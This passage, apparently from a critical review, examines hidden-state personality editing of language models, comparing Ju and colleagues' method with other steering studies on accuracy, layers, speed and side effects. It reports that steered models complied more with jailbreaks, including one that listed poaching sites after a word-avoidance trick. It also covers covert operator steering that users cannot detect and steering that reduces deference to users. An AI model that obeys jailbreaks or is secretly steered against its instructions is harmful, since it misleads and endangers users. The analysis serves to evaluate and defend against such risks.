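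The classifier is highly accurate on short, tidy opinions from GPT-4, but it may also be less accurate on these texts. Mao and colleagues trained it on opinions that average about 42 tokens, while the published Murano answers run to several paragraphs, some of them full of stage directions. When Mao's team applied it to models with no assigned personality, it labeled most answers extraverted or neurotic and few agreeable. The published comparison doesn't include a success rate for unedited answers, which would show how much of each result comes from the classifier's tendency to favor certain labels.

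GPT-4's ratings don't force a choice between traits, so they capture partial changes better. However, the rating prompt tells GPT-4 to respond in the manner of the person described before it asks for a judgment. This could affect the ratings, though it applies equally to the answers before and after editing. The new method's lead in these ratings is the better evidence that it works.

### Why some changes are harder

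Ju and colleagues attribute the differences in difficulty to the distances between traits in the model's middle layers. They say neuroticism and agreeableness lie far apart, which makes it hard to turn one into the other. Extraversion lies between them and is easier to reach from either.

But the distance between two traits is the same in both directions, while the edit's success rate can differ greatly. On LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct, the edit succeeds 78.08% of the time from agreeableness to neuroticism and 3.33% of the time the other way. The explanation also implies that neuroticism should be easier to reach from extraversion than from agreeableness. That is true of this model, but on the other two, the edit succeeds more often from agreeableness (45.21% against 27.40%, and 48.57% against 25.71%).

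The evidence for the distances is weak. It comes from t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions. t-SNE keeps close neighbors together, but the gaps between clusters don't necessarily match the real distances. The plots cover layers 1, 8 and 31, so only layer 8 could represent the middle layers.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, offer some independent support for the layout. They compared the traits' directions in hidden-state space by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Neuroticism was most opposed to agreeableness (−0.55) and somewhat less to extraversion (−0.46), while agreeableness and extraversion were mildly aligned (0.25). Ju's team may therefore be right about which traits are far apart, but cosine similarity is symmetric too, so it can't explain why changing one trait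 to another is so much easier than the reverse.

The target trait predicts the success rates better than distance does. In all three models, edits toward extraversion succeed most often on average, followed by neuroticism and then agreeableness. On LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct, the averages are 94%, 87% and 19%. The classifier's biases probably contribute to this order but can't fully explain it. When Mao's team used IKE on Llama 2 7B Chat without a conflicting prompt, accuracy was highest for agreeableness and lowest for extraversion. The classifier can evidently detect agreeableness, at least when the model has examples of the expected style to copy.

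Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, attribute similar asymmetries to ceiling effects. On their scale from 0 to 100, a model's answers scored 90.8 for compassion without steering, and the strongest steering raised this only to 97.1. Nervousness rose from 13.0 to 96.8. A ceiling effect would explain why Ju's edit from extraversion to agreeableness barely changes the adjective score, since a friendly, enthusiastic answer already fits many of the adjectives for agreeableness.

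It doesn't explain the failures to edit from neuroticism to agreeableness, where there is plenty of room to rise. That edit has to remove anxiety as well as add warmth, and the Murano answer suggests that it only adds warmth.

### Editing every layer or a chosen few

Ju's team applies the procedure at every layer and doesn't test which layers matter. Later researchers usually edit only one or two, and their experiments show that which layers they choose makes a large difference.

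Feng and colleagues added personality vectors to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct at one layer at a time, always with the same strength setting. The average trait score was about 49 without steering. Steering raised it only to 50.5 at layer 5 and 53.0 at layer 10, so edits in the early layers did almost nothing. The score was 56.9 at layer 15, peaked at 71.4 at layer 20 and fell to 56.7 at layer 25. Ju's probes for the same model had already reached 95% of their ceiling in layers 8 to 11, so a layer where a probe can easily read a trait may still be a poor place to change it.

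The best layer also depends on the model. *Steering at the Source* (2026) experimented on the outputs of individual components and found substantial amplification only at particular attention layers, such as layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and, for most traits, layer 20 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Much of the effect of Ju's edits may therefore come from a few layers.

Hoppe and colleagues choose a layer for each trait by how far apart the high and low examples are there, relative to the spread within each group. When they used random layers instead, the average extraversion rating fell from 4.20 to 3.30, slightly below the unsteered model's 3.50. Their measure can keep rising after a probe has reached its maximum score, so it can distinguish between layers that all look perfect by V-information.

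Bhandari and colleagues combine two layers. They choose the first in advance for each trait, by nudging the model slightly at each layer and measuring how much its next-word probabilities change. They choose the second for each prompt, by finding the layer where steering changes the output most. The first layer gets 80% of the weight and the second gets 20%.

On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gap between answers steered up and answers steered down averaged 2.64 points on a five-point scale. The gap was 1.47 with only the layer chosen in advance and 0.98 with only the prompt-specific layer. The order was the same for Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model from Google, with gaps of 2.8, 2.06 and 1.8.

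Bhandari's team didn't test editing every layer, so these figures don't show that editing two layers works better. Their prompts were also neutral, so the edit had no contrary instruction to overcome. Editing every layer could help when the prompt conflicts with the edit, because the model can reintroduce the prompted trait at each layer. Testing this would require running Ju's conflicting prompts with the edits limited to different sets of layers.

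## How far the control reaches and what else it changes

An edit that makes an answer sound anxious could also make the model less accurate or slower. Ju and colleagues tested for both, but their tests cover only a small part of what an edit might change.

### General ability and speed

The team measured general ability with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. For each editing method, the table gives the lowest and highest percentages of correct answers across the three target traits.

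| Model | Unedited | Ju's method | IKE | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.75 | 63.15–63.54 | 60.31–60.55 | 59.16–59.33 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 46.49 | 46.50–46.57 | 42.32–42.54 | 39.94–40.12 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B Base | 63.50 | 63.08–63.57 | 61.37–61.56 | 60.33–60.70 |

Ju's team concludes that the method has minimal impact on general ability. That is fair for Llama 2 and the LLaMA 3.1 base model, whose scores change by less than half a point. But LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct loses 1.2 to 1.6 points, which is more than chance would normally produce on so many questions. The edits also work best on this model, so edits that change the style reliably may disturb other abilities too, though three models are too few to establish this.

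IKE and MEND lose more in every case, even though they change the personality less. IKE's loss may come from its worked examples, which are unrelated to the exam questions. In *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*, Handa, Wu and colleagues found that changing personality through the prompt reduced capability only slightly. Fine-tuning produced the strongest personality but made the models worse at other tasks.

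Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *DPN-LE* that many of the neurons (single units within a layer) that researchers alter to change personality also carry general knowledge, which may explain the loss from internal edits. They limited their own edits to 0.5% of neurons, which preserved reasoning much better than earlier neuron-editing methods did. Ju's method can shift the whole hidden state at every layer, so a more selective version might reduce the loss.

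The method takes little time to set up but slows the model's answers. On one Nvidia A100 processor, training the probes for LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct took 0.1 hours, compared with 0.5 hours of preparation for IKE and 48.5 hours of training for MEND. An edited answer then took 0.56 minutes, compared with 0.21 for MEND and 0.19 for an unedited answer. At those rates, the method would take more total time than MEND after about 8,300 answers.

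The delay is surprising, because the probes need only about 400,000 multiplications per token and the model needs billions. Most of the delay probably comes from the code interrupting the model at each layer, and better engineering could reduce that part. Some may also come from longer answers, since the team timed whole answers rather than individual tokens.

### What the exam leaves out

MMLU is a poor test of the damage these edits might do. A model can answer each question with a single letter, so the edit has only one token to affect. An opinion about Murano runs to hundreds of tokens, and the method may edit every one of them, so small disturbances can build up that can't be seen in a one-letter answer.

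Editing may also have affected the accuracy and detail of some published answers. After the edit from neuroticism to extraversion, the model wrote that Murano had been "the epicenter of glassmaking for over 1,000 years", but Venice moved its glassmakers to the island in 1291. The unedited answer made no such claim. In another edited answer, the model called the glass "a thing that exists" and gave little other information about it. One sentence like the Murano claim can't show that editing makes a model less truthful, and Ju's team didn't test truthfulness.

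The team also didn't measure whether the edited model still refuses dangerous requests, or whether an agreeable edit makes it flatter users and accept their mistakes. Both matter for a chatbot with an adjustable personality, because warmth and compliance could easily increase together. GPT-4 rated each answer only on the target trait, so an edit from neuroticism to extraversion might also change agreeableness or conscientiousness without the team detecting it.

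Ju and colleagues also report no coherence scores, and no human readers judged the edited answers. They left open whether the edits hold up over a long conversation.

### When the prompt wins

Most strikingly, Ju and colleagues found that an edit can override an explicit instruction. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion with Llama 3.3 70B, a model about nine times as large as Ju's.

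Frising and Balcells had the model play 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger. As each one, it answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and briefly explained every answer. The answers gave each character a score on all five traits, and the explanations served as a description of the character. Frising and Balcells then put these descriptions into prompts, asked ten general questions and recorded the model's hidden states. For each trait and layer, they used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the characters' scores.

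These directions worked well for detection. They separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait, most clearly in the middle to late layers, even though the training prompts described characters without naming traits. This partly answers the objection that Ju's probes may detect only a trait word. A language model can evidently represent a trait in a form that connects a description with an adjective, although Ju's probes may not rely on that form.

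Steering was much less reliable. In one test, the model had to choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. Adding the extraversion direction to the hidden states shifted its choices from one kind to the other. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, the model kept choosing extraverted statements however strongly the researchers steered it toward introversion. They saw little effect in open-ended answers, though they judged this by reading examples rather than scoring them.

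Several differences could explain why Ju's edits did better:

- Frising and Balcells changed the hidden states once, at the last token of the prompt. Ju's team repeats the edit for every token of the answer.
- Frising and Balcells added a fixed amount and kept it small, because larger amounts produced gibberish. Ju's method calculates how far each state has to move.
- A character description gives a model far more to follow than Ju's two sentences with a single trait word.
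- Ju's team scored the answers with a classifier and GPT-4, which may pick up changes that a reader of a few examples would miss.

How often the steering is repeated is probably the most important factor. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) compared steering at every token of an answer with steering at every second, third or fourth token. Steering at every token had the strongest effect in all the models they analyzed, followed by steering at every second token.

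Yap (2026) reports a contrary result in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, after steering a version of Qwen 3.5 toward acting on its own instead of asking the user for help. The steering worked when it covered the prompt as well as the answer, but had no measurable effect when it covered only the answer. Ju's edits clearly work, even though they also start after the model has processed the question. The type of behavior may explain the difference. A model may settle whether to ask for help before it starts writing, while it expresses an anxious style again in every sentence. Yap's model also has an unusual design, in which most layers carry earlier text forward as a running summary, so the result may not apply to the models Ju's team used.

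Testing repeated edits against detailed character descriptions would show how much of the disagreement between Ju's team and Frising and Balcells comes from the method.

### Prompting as a rival

Someone who controls the prompt may not need to edit hidden states. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and hidden-state steering on four models and found prompting the most effective overall. Prompting's main weakness was that asking for a slight or a strong emotion produced roughly the same intensity.

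Blas, who also worked on that study, later challenged its conclusion in work with Jia and Ferrara. They argued that earlier researchers had tried too few steering strengths and used scales that didn't suit every layer. After a wider search, steering beat an established personality prompt in open-ended answers in 11 of 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. Combining the two beat either one alone in 13 of the 14. The answers were at most 64 tokens long. The combined method steered in the same direction as the prompt, so the study didn't test conflicting instructions.

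Blas and colleagues also compared six kinds of steering direction. The best was the difference between a model's average hidden states for statements expressing a trait and for statements expressing its opposite. It had the strongest effect in 89.5% of the open-ended comparisons, while no direction based on a probe was strongest in more than 2.1%.

This may be only weak evidence against Ju's method, which also relies on probes, because Blas's team trained its probes on hidden states from yes-or-no answers about the statements. A simple difference of averages from those same states won only 1.2% of the comparisons, so the choice of training text seems to matter more than whether researchers use a probe. Ju's team trains its probes on prompts that differ by one trait word, and richer descriptions might give better directions.

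### Side effects on quality and safety

The study by Banayeeanzade and colleagues comes closest to filling the gaps in Ju's evaluation. It includes LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct, and some of its steering uses probes at every layer, as Ju's does. The table shows some results for steering this model toward emotions such as joy, anger and fear. GPT-4o identified the emotion in each answer and rated fluency and coherence from 1 to 5.

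| Method | Answers with the target emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Probes at all layers, strength 0.55 | 72.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Probes at all layers, strength 0.80 | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Probes at layers 16 and 17, strength 5.0 | 74.5% | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Steering every layer produced the target emotion most often, but only at a strength that left the text barely coherent. The comparison with steering two layers is rough, because the strengths are on different scales and the two-layer probes were trained on different text. Human ratings put the methods in much the same order, but the raters were the researchers themselves.

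Ju's method might avoid some of this damage because it doesn't edit a hidden state once the probe detects the target trait, but we can't tell without coherence scores. The neurotic answers are especially hard to judge, since broken sentences could be the intended style or a sign that the model is failing.

Banayeeanzade's team then ran steered versions of the same model through TrustLLM, a set of tests for truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy and ethics. Joy had some of the most worrying effects. The joyful model complied more often with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It was also less likely to correct false statements in a question, and it showed more bias in its preferences and less awareness of privacy. In one test, a user asked where to find protected species to poach and told the model to avoid the word "the". The unsteered and angry models refused,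 while the joyful one cheerfully listed places to find gorillas and sea turtles.

Anger made the model's language more toxic, as one would expect, but also made the model less likely to leak private information. Banayeeanzade's team suggests that angry answers are shorter and more often refusals.

Personality steering also had side effects, which depended on the method. Raising agreeableness by changing hidden states made the model agree with stereotypes more often. Fine-tuning for neuroticism weakened its resistance to jailbreaks, while prompting for openness improved its awareness of privacy. Ju's experiments target both agreeableness and neuroticism, so Ju's team could look for these effects directly.

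Some of the apparent harm may come from scoring errors. Automatic judges sometimes misscore emotional answers, and scripts that expected a plain yes or no could mark a correct answer wrong because the model added an explanation. In one case, the joyful model corrected a misconception but wrote so much about the happy times after the fall of the Berlin Wall that the judge failed to detect the correction. The poaching example doesn't depend on the scoring, because the model's compliance is clear from the answer itself.

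### One trait or several?

When Blas's team gradually strengthened an edit to one Big Five trait, the scores for the other four tended to change too, though the target trait changed most. The average correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.4 in Qwen3 8B and 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B. The correlations measure how consistently the traits moved together rather than how far they moved, and the averages include only roughly linear trends.

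Yap found even less separation among five traits that matter for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web search. The traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk, and deference to the user. These aren't the Big Five traits, so the study doesn't test Ju's labels directly. Yap trained a probe for each trait, converted it into a steering direction, and ran the model on 50 tasks under each of 36 conditions.

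At a moderate strength, the autonomy direction reduced the average number of times the model asked the user for help from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The other four directions also made the model ask less. The direction for more deference made it less deferential, and the direction for persistence made it less persistent. Yap concludes that all five mainly act on one "agency axis", which runs from deferring to the user to acting independently.

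The scoring makes this axis look more unified than it may be. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the model never asked the user for help, even if it did nothing. In the condition Yap reports for the risk direction, 70% of runs used no tools, compared with 38% without steering, so much of the apparent autonomy could be inactivity. The directions also led to different actions, since the autonomy direction produced a mixture of web searches and running code, while the tool-use direction produced almost only web searches.

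Yap's clearest result is that a high probing score didn't guarantee an influence on behavior, as in the amnesic probing experiments. The probes for risk and tool use worked at the same layer and predicted their labels almost equally well (R² of 0.795 and 0.792, where 1 is perfect). Steering with the tool-use direction made the model use more tools, but steering with the risk direction only suppressed what the model was already doing.

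If the traits in Ju's experiments overlap as they do in Yap's, a successful edit toward "extraversion" could be changing something broader, such as general enthusiasm or willingness to please. Rating every edited answer on all five traits would be an easy way to check.

### Control that the user can't see

Ju's team warns that others could use the method to "covertly manipulate LLM behavior during inference" (when a trained model generates text) and produce answers that go against explicit instructions. The team asks other researchers to pay attention to what happens to models at this stage, but doesn't propose a safeguard.

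Overriding a prompt has legitimate uses. A company may want its support chatbot to stay calm even when a user tries to provoke it. It could write this into the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message, but experienced users can often get a model to ignore such instructions. They cannot remove an edit to the hidden states, though they can try to counteract it with text. Steering failed against Frising and Balcells's character descriptions, which suggests that this will sometimes work.

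The edit is hard to notice because it leaves no text in the prompt and the model's weights still match the published ones. If an operator secretly steers a chatbot toward neuroticism, a user who asks about a bank or a medicine may take the worried tone as a judgment about the product. Asking the chatbot to be neutral may not remove that tone. The operator needs access to the model's internal states, which anyone who runs an openly available model has.

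Banayeeanzade's team recommends that operators tell users when steering is active, obtain consent before using it to persuade, limit its strength and keep a record of the settings. They also advise repeating safety tests whenever the steering changes, a recommendation that the results for joy strongly support. These measures protect users only if operators are willing to follow them.

Yap suggests detecting unauthorized steering by monitoring the hidden states while a model processes the prompt. That would miss most of Ju's edits, which continue while the model generates its answer. An auditor would have to monitor the hidden states during the answer too, for example by running the same text through an unedited copy of the model and comparing the two. The comparison requires the operator's full prompt and access to the running system, neither of which an ordinary user has.
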